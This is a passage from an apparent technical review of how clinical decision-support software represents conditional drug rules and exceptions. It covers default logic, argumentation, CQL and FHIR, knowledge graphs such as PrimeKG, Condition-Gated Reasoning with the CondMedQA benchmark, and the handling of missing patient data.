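The best-known formal version comes from the computer scientist Raymond Reiter. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, a report that became a journal article in 1980, treats conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default rule has three parts, which University of Groningen's *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* names the prerequisite, the justifications and the consequent:

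prerequisite : justifications / consequent

The program infers the consequent if it has established the prerequisite and has established nothing that contradicts a justification. It therefore needs evidence for the prerequisite but not for the justifications.

Two default rules are enough for the patient with hypertension.

1. Hypertension : not both renal arteries narrowed / give lisinopril
2. Hypertension and both renal arteries narrowed : no reason to avoid amlodipine / give amlodipine

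| | Before the scan | After the scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known facts | Hypertension | Hypertension, both renal arteries narrowed |
| Rule 1 | Applies, because nothing known contradicts its justification | Blocked, because the scan contradicts its justification |
| Rule 2 | Doesn't apply, because half of its prerequisite is missing | Applies |
| Conclusion | Give lisinopril | Give amlodipine |

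The scan added a fact and removed a conclusion, which classical logic doesn't allow.

Reiter calls a finished set of beliefs an extension. In the University of Groningen's definition, the test of a candidate set starts with the known facts and adds whatever follows from them logically. It then adds the consequent of every default rule whose prerequisite is present and whose justifications the candidate set doesn't contradict. The candidate is an extension if this procedure rebuilds it exactly. After the scan, a set containing both diagnoses and "give lisinopril" fails because it contradicts the justification of rule 1, so no rule adds lisinopril. The set with both diagnoses and "give amlodipine" passes.

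Before the scan, the program has no evidence that the arteries are narrowed or blocked, but it has not established that they are open. Its recommendation is the same whether a scan was normal or nobody ordered one.

The result depends on how the developer writes the exception. Suppose rule 1 doesn't mention the arteries, and a separate default rule advises against lisinopril when both are narrowed. After the scan there are two extensions, one for giving the drug and one for withholding it, and the logic provides no way to choose between them. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) proposes using general knowledge only when no more specific knowledge applies. A rule for people with hypertension and narrowed arteries would therefore override a rule for everyone with hypertension.

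That works when one group of patients is a subset of the other, but comorbidities seldom fit this pattern. For the 72-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, one rule suggests pioglitazone for the diabetes and another excludes it because of the heart failure. Neither disease is a special case of the other, so somebody has to decide that the safety rule takes priority.

### Arguments that attack each other

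Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation gives the same answers by a different method. The developer lists arguments and records which attack which. In the most cautious version of the theory, the program accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if arguments it has already accepted defeat all the attackers.

The program starts with one argument for giving lisinopril, that it treats high blood pressure. Nothing attacks this argument, so the program recommends the drug. The scan adds a second argument, that both renal arteries are narrowed, which attacks the first. Nothing attacks the second argument, so the program withdraws the recommendation. If surgeons later open both arteries with stents, a third argument, that the arteries are now open, attacks the second, and the program recommends lisinopril again. All three arguments stay in the program, so it can show a doctor why the advice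 changed twice.

When two arguments attack each other, the program needs a priority to choose between them. *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) gives the example of a patient with bleeding in the gut. One recommendation is to give aspirin because it reduces clotting, and another is to avoid it because it increases bleeding. In the paper's method, preferring the attacked argument to its attacker reverses the attack. If the patient insists on medication, the program follows the recommendation to give aspirin. If the patient has no preference and the doctor ranks avoiding bleeding above reducing clotting, it follows the recommendation to avoid aspirin.

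Priorities make the value judgement visible, which is useful for relative contraindications. But few doctors would give aspirin to a bleeding patient because the patient insisted, so a developer should not let preferences override absolute contraindications.

Čyras and Oliveira also suggest switching to ibuprofen if it is available. That is a poor solution, because ibuprofen can cause bleeding in the gut too. No argument in their example attacks the suggestion, but only because the example leaves out this risk.

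### Exceptions that nobody listed

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, used the term "qualification problem" for the general difficulty that no finite list names every exception to a rule about the real world. The lisinopril label covers angioedema, pregnancy and several drug combinations. A longer list might add that the patient can't swallow tablets, already takes the same drug under a brand name, or has a bottle from a contaminated batch.

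McCarthy's answer, circumscription, gives the rule a single catch-all exception. For example, people with high blood pressure should get lisinopril unless something about the case is abnormal. Separate statements define what counts as abnormal, such as narrowing in both renal arteries, and the program assumes no more abnormality than the facts require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes this as believing whatever is true in all the minimal models of one's information, here the possible situations with the fewest abnormalities. The developer can add an exception by writing one new statement, without changing the main rule.

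Writing conditions as rules makes a list of exceptions easier to extend, but it doesn't supply the missing entries. A set of rules can be complete only relative to a source, for example by including every contraindication on the US lisinopril label of February 2026. A program that finds no exception should therefore report which list it checked and when, rather than call the drug safe.

### From MYCIN to computer-interpretable guidelines

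MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred if-then rules. Many rules came with a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 showing how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. If two rules identified the same bacterium with factors of 0.7 and 0.4, MYCIN combined them as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.82.

One MYCIN rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight. William Clancey, who worked on the system, later pointed out that the rule included the age limit but not the reason for it, which is that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason might still use tetracycline for a child with a life-threatening infection and no alternative.

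Arden Syntax, which dates from 1989, divides medical knowledge into modules that each make one decision. Each module has slots for the event that triggers it (such as a new potassium result), the data it needs, its logic and the resulting action. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) notes that early versions lacked a shared model of patient data. Developers put each hospital's database queries in curly braces, and another hospital had to rewrite them before it could use the module.

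A module for one alert also can't easily represent treatment that takes place over months. Computer-interpretable guidelines, written in languages such as PROforma and GLIF, represent a whole guideline as a network of decisions, actions and requests for information. According to *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026), all of these formats need extensive manual work.

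### One rule in Clinical Quality Language

The main current standards come from HL7, an organisation that sets formats for exchanging health data. Its FHIR standard divides a medical record into units called resources, such as a Condition for a diagnosis or an Observation for a test result. Clinical Quality Language (CQL) expresses logic that uses those resources. Here is the lisinopril rule in CQL, with invented identifiers for the code lists.

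```
library FirstDrugForHypertension version '1.0.0'
using FHIR version '4.0.1'
valueset "Hypertension": 'urn:example:hypertension'
valueset "Both renal arteries narrowed": 'urn:example:bilateral-ras'
context Patient

define "Has hypertension":
  exists [Condition: "Hypertension"]

define "Has exception":
  exists [Condition: "Both renal arteries narrowed"]

define "Suggest lisinopril":
  "Has hypertension" and not "Has exception"
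```

| Part | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| `library`, `version` | Names the file and its version, so that staff can trace advice to the text behind it |
| `using FHIR` | Sets the data format that the rule expects |
| `valueset` | Points to the list of diagnosis codes that count as the condition |
| `context Patient` | Runs the rule on one patient at a time |
| `[Condition: ...]` | Fetches the patient's diagnoses with a code on that list |
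| `exists` | Gives "true" if the fetch finds at least one diagnosis |
| `define` | Names a result so that other lines can use it |
| `and not` | Blocks the suggestion if the exception is on record |

Combining `not` with `exists` works much like a justification in default logic, because a patient whose record has no code for narrowed arteries is treated as not having them. FHIR can mark a diagnosis as refuted or resolved, but this short rule ignores those marks, so it would withhold lisinopril from someone whose scan had ruled the narrowing out. A rule for real use would filter out such entries.

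CQL only determines whether a condition is true. A FHIR resource called PlanDefinition links the result to an action. Its `trigger` field sets when the check runs, its `condition` field names the CQL result and can label it "applicability", and its `action` field holds the step to take, such as drafting a prescription.

Another resource, ClinicalUseDefinition, describes the drug itself. Its `type` field marks an entry as an indication, contraindication, interaction, undesirable effect or warning, and `subject` identifies the product. A contraindication also has fields for the disease, its stage or status, comorbidities and other treatments. The format could hold most of what a careful drug database needs, but a developer who copied the British labels into it would still record narrowed renal arteries as a contraindication for ramipril and a warning for lisinopril.

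To run a rule, software compiles CQL into the Expression Logical Model, a form that is easier for machines to process. *PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how another standard, CDS Hooks, brings the result to the doctor. When the doctor opens a patient's record, the record system calls the rule service, which returns a "card" with advice.

### Merging guidelines for one patient

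Writing a separate set of rules for each disease would repeat the problem of the 79-year-old with five guidelines and 12 drugs. *Towards a goal-oriented methodology* (Kogan, Peleg and colleagues, 2020) describes GoCom, a system that combines single-disease guidelines written in PROforma. The developers labelled each treatment in these guidelines with its goal and its effects on the body. GoCom runs each guideline on the patient's data and builds a tree of goals for each disease. When the patient develops a new problem, GoCom checks the trees for conflicts and proposes alternative plans that avoid them.

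It can detect two kinds of conflict between guidelines. One guideline may recommend starting a drug that another recommends stopping, including when one names the drug and the other names its class. Two guidelines may also have opposite goals, such as raising and lowering blood pressure.

In the larger of two evaluations, 27 final-year medical students and interns worked through six realistic cases with and without GoCom. With GoCom, the completeness of their plans rose from 0.31 to 0.78 and correctness from 0.68 to 0.83, both on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a pilot with ten students, completeness rose from 0.44 to 0.71, but correctness was already above 0.9 without the system and didn't change significantly. GoCom seems mainly to have helped participants include things they would have left out. Experienced doctors might gain less. GoCom also would not detect a conflict outside its two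 types, such as ramipril for someone with a narrowed artery to their only kidney.

In *ROAD2H*, Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (2023) added argumentation to a commercial record system in Serbia, for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) who also had heart or kidney disease. Five lung specialists each tested it on 20 simulated patients. They rejected every proposed care plan in only 1% of cases, though in 27% they first had to remove two mistranslated recommendations. All the conflicts came from a single guideline, and the study did not compare the system with doctors working unaided.

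The specialists chose the plan at the top of the screen in 72% of cases, even though the plans were in no particular order. In one example, the patient had heart disease, and the top plan included an inhaler the doctor had selected, of a type that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The warning appeared with an alternative plan that left the inhaler out. A system can correctly detect a conflict and still present it in a way that a busy doctor misses.

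### What written rules cost

Explicit rules have two advantages. They produce the same answer every time they are given the same record, whereas three runs of GPT-5.4 on the same cancer case often differed. And when the answer is wrong, someone can find the line that caused the error and correct it for every later patient.

Writing the rules is slow. Gencturk, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services*, wrote rules for patients with several diseases. According to Abioye and colleagues, medical experts had to help write 296 rules for the project. People also make mistakes when they turn medical text into code, partly because few of them understand both. In *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine*, each quality measure was first rewritten in simplified sentences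 that clinicians could check, and the first drafts contained many errors in logic and medical content.

The source text can be wrong or vague as well. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that an AI review of 28 recently updated cancer guidelines found mistakes in formulas for predicting how a disease will develop. One mistake, in a score for chronic myeloid leukaemia, could have classed a high-risk patient as low-risk and changed the first treatment. Translating that guideline faithfully into rules would have copied the error into software. The paper also reports that the models couldn't yet update guidelines well enough on their own, so people still have to revise both the guideline and the rules that depend on it.

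Rules also depend on coded data. A rule that looks for a diagnosis code won't find the narrowing if it appears only in a radiologist's letter. *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language* notes that inconsistent coding between systems makes electronic quality measures less accurate. Eapen, Adaramewa and Li (2026), in *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language*, modified a CQL program to send yes-or-no questions to a language model whenever a rule refers to free text. Two locally run models answered with 72% and 93% accuracy. This lets rules use far more of the record, but the answers are no longer fully predictable.

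### Rules drafted by language models

Language models could save work by writing the first draft of the rules. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn NICE's cancer guidelines into answer set programming, a rule language in which "not" means the program has no record of something. The model listed the medical terms, then the relationships between them, and then wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text.

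For lung cancer, 54.8% of the translations were correct. A simpler method that wrote the rules in one step got 58.2% correct, a difference that could be due to chance. Results were better for pancreatic cancer, the source of the worked examples in the model's instructions. The most common error was leaving out a detail, such as the word "urgent", and invented content was rare.

The researchers also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. On average, 89% of the recommendations for a patient were correct, and the program produced 77% of those it should have. Most errors arose when the model extracted facts from the descriptions, and the rules were usually sound. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest went untested.

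People also make mistakes when writing these rules. One of the researchers' worked examples for the model translates "aged 60 and over" as older than 60, which would leave out a 60-year-old. The model's own version of that rule had the right limit.

Xie and Du had DeepSeek-V3.1 draft rules from 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT-2 inhibitors. An expert who checked 565 rules found 80.1% exactly right. More than half of the errors involved a lost condition. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" could become a rule that no longer required the patient to have type 2 diabetes, because only the heading mentioned it.

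After correcting the rules, Xie and Du looked for conflicts using a solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. They found 37 pairs of rules that contained opposing recommendations for exactly the same patients. In another 2,442 pairs the conditions overlapped, so the conflict affected only patients who met both, such as someone whose kidney disease is a reason to prescribe the drug and whose low blood pressure is a reason not to. Poole's preference for the more specific rule can't settle these overlapping cases.

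They also tested the automatic pipeline, without the corrections, against language models working alone. The pipeline reached an F1 of 0.861 and GPT-5 reached 0.298, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both missed conflicts and false alarms lower the score. However, the test pairs came from the pipeline's own output, which experts then corrected, so the test may have left out conflicts that the pipeline missed entirely.

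Abioye and colleagues converted flowcharts of five cancer pathways from the British health service directly into CQL. All the code compiled, which shows only that its syntax was valid. In the best configuration, 48.9% of the flowchart boxes passed a check for whether a computer could evaluate them unambiguously. Many failed because the original wording was vague, such as "high risk of lung cancer" with no threshold. In a test with 25 invented patients, the software sent 18 down the correct path and flagged the other seven for human review.

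When the software couldn't compute a criterion, it filled in "false" and added a note for reviewers. That is cautious if a treatment requires the criterion, because the treatment then doesn't go ahead, but it would be dangerous if the criterion were an exception. If "Has exception" were set to false in the lisinopril rule above, the rule would recommend the drug for every patient with hypertension.

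Models do worse without a guideline to translate. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write rules for sorting COVID-19 patients by risk, giving them only the variables that an existing hospital system used. The models' rules agreed with the hospital's in about 32% to 82% of 3,277 assessments, depending on the model and the prompt. Some disagreements may have been reasonable, since the hospital's rules are one team's judgement. The models were older than those available now.

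Gupta and colleagues argue that a partly wrong rule is better than a missing one because a reviewer can correct it more easily. This holds only if someone reviews every rule before use. Otherwise, a rule that has lost its condition is worse than a missing one, because the system will apply it to patients it was never meant for.

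## Conditions in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is quicker to build than a set of hand-written rules, because a program can assemble it from existing databases or a language model can extract it from text. But the links in most graphs have no field for the conditions under which they apply.

### What a three-part fact leaves out

PrimeKG is a public knowledge graph of diseases, drugs and biology. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes how it combines 20 sources into 129,375 entities and about four million links. Counting each link once, 9,388 are indications, 30,675 are contraindications and 2,568 are off-label uses, which a regulator hasn't approved. The contraindications distinguish PrimeKG from comparable graphs, which mostly recorded only which drugs treat which diseases.

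Each link holds two entities and a type of relation, as in "drug, treats, disease". A program can still use these links to apply some contraindications. It can list the drugs for hypertension, then remove any with a contraindication link to another of the patient's diseases. If the graph has a contraindication link between lisinopril and narrowing of both renal arteries, the program removes lisinopril from the 68-year-old's list.

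Subtraction works only when a single disease rules out a drug. A link between metformin and kidney disease is either present or absent, so it can't record the eGFR thresholds. A link between ramipril and a narrowed renal artery can't also include the condition that the patient has only one kidney. Parekh and colleagues point out that "treats" links don't record which drug is the usual first choice.

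Some relations are true only under a condition. In *CondRelBench*, Anuyah, Dong and colleagues (2026) quote a study in which having two or more births lowered breast cancer risk only among women with a BRCA1 mutation. Storing the finding as "two or more births, lowers risk of, breast cancer" turns it into a claim about all women, which the study doesn't support. Anuyah and colleagues call this error "relation overgeneralization".

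PrimeKG also attaches text to many drugs and diseases, including descriptions of what a drug is for. This text may still include an applicability condition, but a program that only follows links won't find it.

### How Condition-Gated Reasoning works

In February 2026 Parekh and colleagues proposed Condition-Gated Reasoning, which gives every fact a fourth part, a list of conditions. It has six steps.

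1. A language model reads the source documents and writes each fact as two entities, a relation and a list of conditions. From a passage on urinary tract infections, for example, it extracts "infection, diagnosed by, symptoms alone" with the condition "young healthy women".
2. A program replaces different names for the same thing with one standard name, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" become a single entity. Two entities can have several links with different conditions, and each link keeps the text that supports it.
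3. A language model receives the question and every distinct condition in the graph, and marks each condition true, false or unknown. If the question is about a five-year-old boy, "in children" is true, "in adults" is false and "kidney impairment" is unknown.
4. The program finds the entities closest in meaning to the question's keywords and follows links outwards from them. It skips any link that fails the gate described below.
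5. It ranks the paths it has found and keeps the top three.
6. A language model receives the question, those paths and their supporting text, and writes the answer.

The gate is a product with one factor for each condition on the link:

gate = [condition 1 is not false] × [condition 2 is not false] × …

A factor is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, so one false condition closes the link. A condition whose truth is unknown leaves the link open, much as in default logic. A link with no conditions is always open.

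The ranking formula adds up how similar the entity at the end of a path is to each keyword in the question:

score = similarity(end, keyword 1) + similarity(end, keyword 2) + …

This formula doesn't include conditions, so a drug that the source recommends specifically for pregnant women scores no higher when the patient is pregnant.

### The hypertension patient in the graph

For the 68-year-old, the search starts at hypertension and reaches three drugs. Losartan is an ARB, which blocks the action of angiotensin II and so poses a similar kidney risk.

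| Treatment link | Conditions on the link | Check against the question | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypertension to lisinopril | Renal arteries not both narrowed; not pregnant | First condition is false | 0, closed |
| Hypertension to losartan | Renal arteries not both narrowed | False | 0, closed |
| Hypertension to amlodipine | None | Nothing to check | 1, open |

Only amlodipine reaches the final step, so the model recommends it.

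This works because the exception is attached to the "treats" link. If the treatment and the exception come from different documents, the model may extract a "treats" link with no conditions and a separate contraindication link, much as in PrimeKG. Parekh and colleagues don't describe a step that copies the exception onto the "treats" link. One of the facts they extracted is that misoprostol, a drug that protects the stomach, is contraindicated in wanted pregnancies, with "pregnant women" as the condition. A pregnant patient meets that condition, so the link is open, and the model writing the answer has to treat it as a reason against the drug.

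Exceptions also have to be written as requirements, because the gate treats every condition as one. The extraction step, however, may list either conditions under which a fact holds or conditions under which it doesn't. In another of the paper's examples, a five-year-old with pneumonia has no allergies, so "penicillin allergy" is false. According to the paper, links with that condition stay open for this child, but the formula would close them and would open them for a child who is allergic. Writing the condition as "no penicillin allergy" solves both problems, provided the extraction model does so every time.

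### The CondMedQA benchmark

To test the method, the team built CondMedQA, a set of 100 questions in which a fact about the patient changes the answer. One asks which antibiotic to use for Lyme disease in a pregnant patient. The expected answer is amoxicillin, and without the pregnancy it would be doxycycline. A question has to meet five criteria:

1. It names a specific condition of the patient, here pregnancy.
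2. A standard answer exists for patients without the condition.
3. The correct answer for this patient is different.
4. The standard answer is right in typical cases, and the other answer is right because of the condition.
5. The condition causes the change, so removing it brings back the standard answer.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the candidate questions from pairs of Wikipedia articles, along with both answers and an explanation of why they differ. Software discarded duplicates, questions that had no patient condition, questions with more than one valid answer, and questions whose two answers were the same. Members of the research team then checked the remaining questions against medical references and corrected or rejected them.

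| Type | Questions | Example | Expected answer | Answer without the condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other diseases and organ function | 57 | Which antidepressant for major depression is contraindicated in bulimia? | Bupropion | Sertraline |
| Choice of test | 23 | Which scan is preferred for suspected appendicitis in children? | Ultrasound | CT |
| Pregnancy, childhood and old age | 16 | Which antibiotic for Lyme disease in pregnancy? | Amoxicillin | Doxycycline |
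| Other drugs and genes | 4 | Which drug replaces rifampin for tuberculosis in a patient taking HIV protease inhibitors? | Rifabutin | Rifampin |

The bupropion question doesn't meet the benchmark's own criteria. It names a condition, bulimia, but without that condition it becomes "Which antidepressant for major depression is contraindicated?" That question has no standard answer, and sertraline is certainly not one, so the second criterion fails. The fourth and fifth also fail, because sertraline isn't correct in typical cases and removing the condition doesn't make it correct. The two answers differ only because they belong to different questions, one about which drug to avoid and the other about which to prescribe. A model could answer the bupropion question correctly by recalling a single fact.

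A question about which antidepressant to give a patient with bulimia would be closer to the intended test. It would still need revision, because the source text lists both sertraline and fluoxetine as alternatives.

### How strong the results are

The main measure is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the expected one apart from minor formatting differences. StructRAG, which organises documents into structures before the model answers, was the best of the other methods.

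| Method | GPT-5.2 | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 22% | 34% | 30% |
| Model alone, reasoning step by step | 40% | 49% | 50% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 44% | 44% | 47% |
| StructRAG | 62% | – | – |
| Condition-Gated Reasoning, all links open | 57% | – | – |
| Condition-Gated Reasoning | 82% | 55% | 52% |

The comparison with all links open is the most informative, because both versions use the same graph and search method. Gating added 25 points. It also added 14 points on MedHopQA, a set of 400 questions that require facts from several documents but mostly don't test patient conditions. Some of the benefit may come from removing irrelevant text rather than from catching exceptions.

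With the two smaller models, the gains over step-by-step reasoning were only 6 and 2 points, which could easily be chance with 100 questions. For Llama, the method scored lower on word overlap, a more forgiving measure (54 against 59). The lead was also small on 35 conditional questions that the team took from MedHopQA rather than writing them itself. With GPT-5.2, the method got 28 right and the best rival, MedRAG, got 26, but MedRAG scored higher on word overlap.

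Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference answer, which probably explains why GPT-5.2 on its own scored below a much smaller Llama model. GPT-5.2 scored higher on word overlap, 41 to 36. The prompt for Condition-Gated Reasoning instructs the model to use the shortest term a clinician would use on a ward round, such as "MRI" instead of the full name. If the other methods' prompts lacked such instructions, part of the 20-point lead over StructRAG on exact match is due to answer style. The lead on word overlap is about 15 points.

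The retrieval and graph methods all received the source documents for each question, so the scores don't reflect cases in which a search misses the page that states the exception.

The answer key's accuracy is also uncertain. Three reviewers with medical expertise checked 30 of the questions. They almost always agreed on whether a question was conditional, so the bupropion example may be unusual. But all three agreed on whether the answer was accurate for only 20 of the 30 questions (66.7%). One answer that counted against the method looks correct. The question was which drug "should be replaced" in standard tuberculosis treatment for a patient on HIV protease inhibitors. The model's answer was rifampin, which is the drug to replace, but the key lists rifabutin, the replacement.

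Parekh and colleagues sorted the method's 18 errors by cause. In 11 of them, the right answer was in the graph but not among the top-ranked paths. For scrub typhus in pregnancy, the graph contained azithromycin with the condition "pregnancy", but the model answered doxycycline, the usual drug. They attribute this to the ranking and suggest adding a term for how well a link's conditions match the patient. Ranking explains why azithromycin was missing, but not why the doxycycline link was still open for a pregnant patient, which is the error the gate was meant to prevent.

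Five more errors came from building the graph. In one, the program that standardises names turned SSRI, a class of antidepressants, into SsrI endonuclease, an enzyme that cuts DNA.

### Getting the conditions out of the text

Anuyah and colleagues tested the extraction step separately in November 2026. Annotators marked 1,397 facts and their conditions in 200 research papers on the genetics of prostate cancer, and language models then tried to extract them. The best model that worked from a prompt alone, GPT-5.4-mini, recovered about 25% of the facts in full. On simpler passages that the researchers generated from templates, the best such model recovered 87%.

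GPT-5.4-mini found both entities and the relation for 34% of the facts in the papers, but it missed the condition or got it wrong for roughly a quarter of those. These facts are fewer than the ones it missed entirely, but like rules that lose a condition, they may do more harm, because the gate lets them through for every patient.

The results may be better for clinical text, since genetics papers are harder to read than the Wikipedia articles behind CondMedQA. Fine-tuning also helped. FLAN-T5, a small model trained on annotated examples from the same kind of paper, recovered 34% of the facts in full. Parekh and colleagues got the same word-overlap score with three extraction models on 20 CondMedQA questions, but a sample that small could miss a considerable difference.

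### When the only sign is a laboratory value

CondMedQA questions name the patient's condition, but a hospital record may contain only a creatinine result, with no diagnosis of kidney disease. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from cases like this in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, using anonymised hospital records from the MIMIC-IV research collection and contraindications from PrimeKG.

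In 29.9% of 28,582 intensive care stays, a laboratory result, such as creatinine above 2.0 mg/dL, pointed to a problem that was missing from the coded diagnoses, and the patient was receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for that problem. This is not a rate of medical errors, because doctors in intensive care can see the laboratory result even if nobody has coded the problem, and they may have good reason to give the drug anyway.

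The benchmark has 3,200 yes-or-no questions in matched pairs. Each pair asks about two drugs that the same patient received, and the right answer is "yes" for only one of them. Half of the questions are about contraindications, where the condition shows up in laboratory results or a chest X-ray report. The rest are about side effects and the proteins that drugs act on.

The researchers had to remove several shortcuts that revealed the answers. At first, drugs with the answer "no" often had no list of contraindications in the graph. Once every drug had a list, the lists for drugs with the answer "yes" were about three times as long as those for drugs with the answer "no".

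In one question, an 83-year-old woman is taking vancomycin, an antibiotic. She has no coded diagnoses, but her creatinine is 4.3 to 4.4 mg/dL, which indicates severe kidney impairment. PrimeKG lists kidney disease as a contraindication to vancomycin. The model answered each question four times, each time with different evidence. For the vancomycin question, the table gives the probability the model assigned to "yes", the right answer according to PrimeKG. The other columns show balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on questions where the right answer is "yes" and on those where it is "no". Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

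| Evidence added to the basic record | Vancomycin question | Contraindications, laboratory results | Contraindications, X-ray reports | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.011 | 50.7% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Laboratory results and imaging | 0.026 | 51.6% | 51.9% | 49.8% |
| PrimeKG's list for the drug | 0.002 | 56.0% | 54.6% | 53.2% |
| Both | 0.651 | 63.6% | 75.1% | 65.1% |

Neither source helped much without the other. Even with both, Qwen3.5-35B got about a third of the questions wrong, and it did worse when it had to interpret a number than when a report named the finding. The model is fairly small and had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so a stronger model might do considerably better.

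A second test supports the idea that the model was using the graph's links. The model had to pick the one drug out of five that conflicted with something in the patient's record. With both sources, it chose correctly for 57.5% of 1,244 patients. When the researchers deleted only the one relevant link from the text, accuracy fell to 29.9%, about the same as with no added evidence.

The model was also less accurate with incomplete lists. On 720 questions about facts in the graph, its balanced accuracy fell from 91.3% to 71.8% when Du and colleagues cut the lists off at 12 entries, apparently because it treated unlisted links as nonexistent. PrimeKG lists a median of 43 side effects per drug, so a short extract will often omit the relevant one.

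All of these scores are measured against PrimeKG's list of contraindications, which is sometimes wrong. It lists fondaparinux, a blood thinner, as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to another blood thinner, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for that reaction. When the researchers compared PrimeKG with prescribing in 183,950 hospital admissions, they found that doctors consistently avoided the drug for 649 of its contraindications, while prescribing contradicted 1,817 others. Some of those 1,817 may still be correct, since very ill patients receive many drugs despite the risks. But the model followed both groups of links about equally, and 290 of the benchmark's 800 contraindication pairs depend on links that the prescribing contradicts.

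So the benchmark measures whether a model can connect a patient's results to a stored fact, and a high score wouldn't mean that its advice was right. For example, doctors give vancomycin to people with poor kidney function, at an adjusted dose and with blood tests to check the level of the drug. PrimeKG's link doesn't record the dose or the tests, so the expected answer is simply that the drug is contraindicated.

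The benchmark has a similar problem with kidney impairment, because it applies the same creatinine limit of 2.0 mg/dL whichever drug the question is about. It would miss the 78-year-old woman whose creatinine is only 1.3 mg/dL, even though the FDA advises against starting metformin in patients like her. A graph that stored the eGFR threshold as a condition on the metformin link could catch her case, as long as the program compared that threshold with her test result and not with a general label such as "kidney disease".

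## When a condition is unknown

A program can compare metformin's eGFR threshold with a test result only if the patient has had the test. For a program, then, an applicability condition can be met, not met or unknown. For example, one condition for prescribing lisinopril is that the patient is not pregnant. The record of a 30-year-old woman with high blood pressure may list her as pregnant, list her as not pregnant, or contain nothing about pregnancy.

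The general claim that lisinopril treats high blood pressure is true in all three cases. In the last case, nobody can yet say whether the drug is right for her, and the program has to address that uncertainty before it answers.

### The closed-world assumption

Many databases rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that isn't recorded as false. Raymond Reiter gave it a formal definition in 1978. It works well when a list is complete. If a name isn't on an airline's passenger list, that person has no seat on the flight. The open-world assumption treats a missing entry as unknown.

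Medical records are seldom complete enough to justify the closed-world assumption. In an online discussion about patient data, one participant suggested that it is fair to assume a patient doesn't take a drug if nobody has stated that they do. Rubin (2007), a doctor at Stanford, replied that this is dangerous because "omissions on drug histories happen all the time". Rubin also thought it dangerous to generalise about when either assumption is safe in health care.

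The assumption can fail for several common conditions.

- Pregnancy: a woman who is five weeks pregnant may not know it yet, so her record shows nothing. A program that reads this as "not pregnant" could suggest lisinopril despite the boxed warning.
- Allergy: an empty allergy list may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked.
- Kidney function: a patient with no diagnosis of kidney disease may have healthy kidneys, no recent test, or a bad result that nobody coded, like the 83-year-old woman taking vancomycin.

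Some record systems distinguish patients with no known allergies from patients nobody has asked. Oracle's *allergy intolerance* describes an interface that has one code for "no known allergies" and another for "no known medication allergies". If nobody has asked the patient, the interface returns an empty reply. A program that searches only for penicillin allergy finds nothing in any of these cases, so it must also check for the "no known" codes to find out whether anyone asked.

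Developers can also treat only part of a record as complete. A hospital's list of the drugs its nurses gave during a stay may be reliable enough for the closed-world assumption, while the list of drugs the patient takes at home is not.

### Missing values in Clinical Quality Language

Clinical Quality Language (CQL) represents missing information as `null`. According to HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1*, comparing a number with null gives null. If a patient has no eGFR result, the statement "eGFR is below 30" is therefore neither true nor false. But the `exists` operator returns false for an empty list, so the same missing result can produce "unknown" or "no", depending on how the developer writes the rule.

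The result also depends on what the software does with a null. HL7's *Using CQL With FHIR*, a draft guide for developers, explains that a null in a criterion counts as false. The table shows how four simplified rules would handle a patient with type 2 diabetes, no kidney test and no diagnosis of kidney disease. In each rule, `eGFR` means the latest result.

| Rule | Value of the criterion | What the program does |
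| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggest metformin if `eGFR >= 30` | Null, counted as false | Makes no suggestion |
| Suggest metformin if `(eGFR < 30) is not true` | True | Suggests metformin |
| Suggest metformin if `not exists [Condition: "Severe kidney disease"]` | True | Suggests metformin |
| Show a warning if `eGFR < 30` | Null, counted as false | Shows no warning |

The first two rules give the same answer for every patient who has a test result, so a developer who tried them only on complete records would not notice the difference. As with the cancer flowcharts, counting an unknown as false is risky when the rule is meant to warn about a drug.

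HL7's guide recommends the `is not true` pattern for a field that marks an order as "do not perform". That makes sense because an ordinary order can leave this field empty. If a developer used the same pattern for kidney function, the program would approve metformin for people whose kidney function had never been tested.

A safer rule checks whether the eGFR value is missing. If `eGFR is null`, the program can ask for a test. A developer can also make the rule treat results more than a year old as missing, in line with the FDA's advice to test at least annually.

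If a record dates a test only to "2025", a CQL query checking whether the test took place before 15 February 2025 returns null. Some records contain the word "unknown" as a value, which CQL doesn't treat as null unless the developer converts it.

### Unknown conditions in condition-gated reasoning

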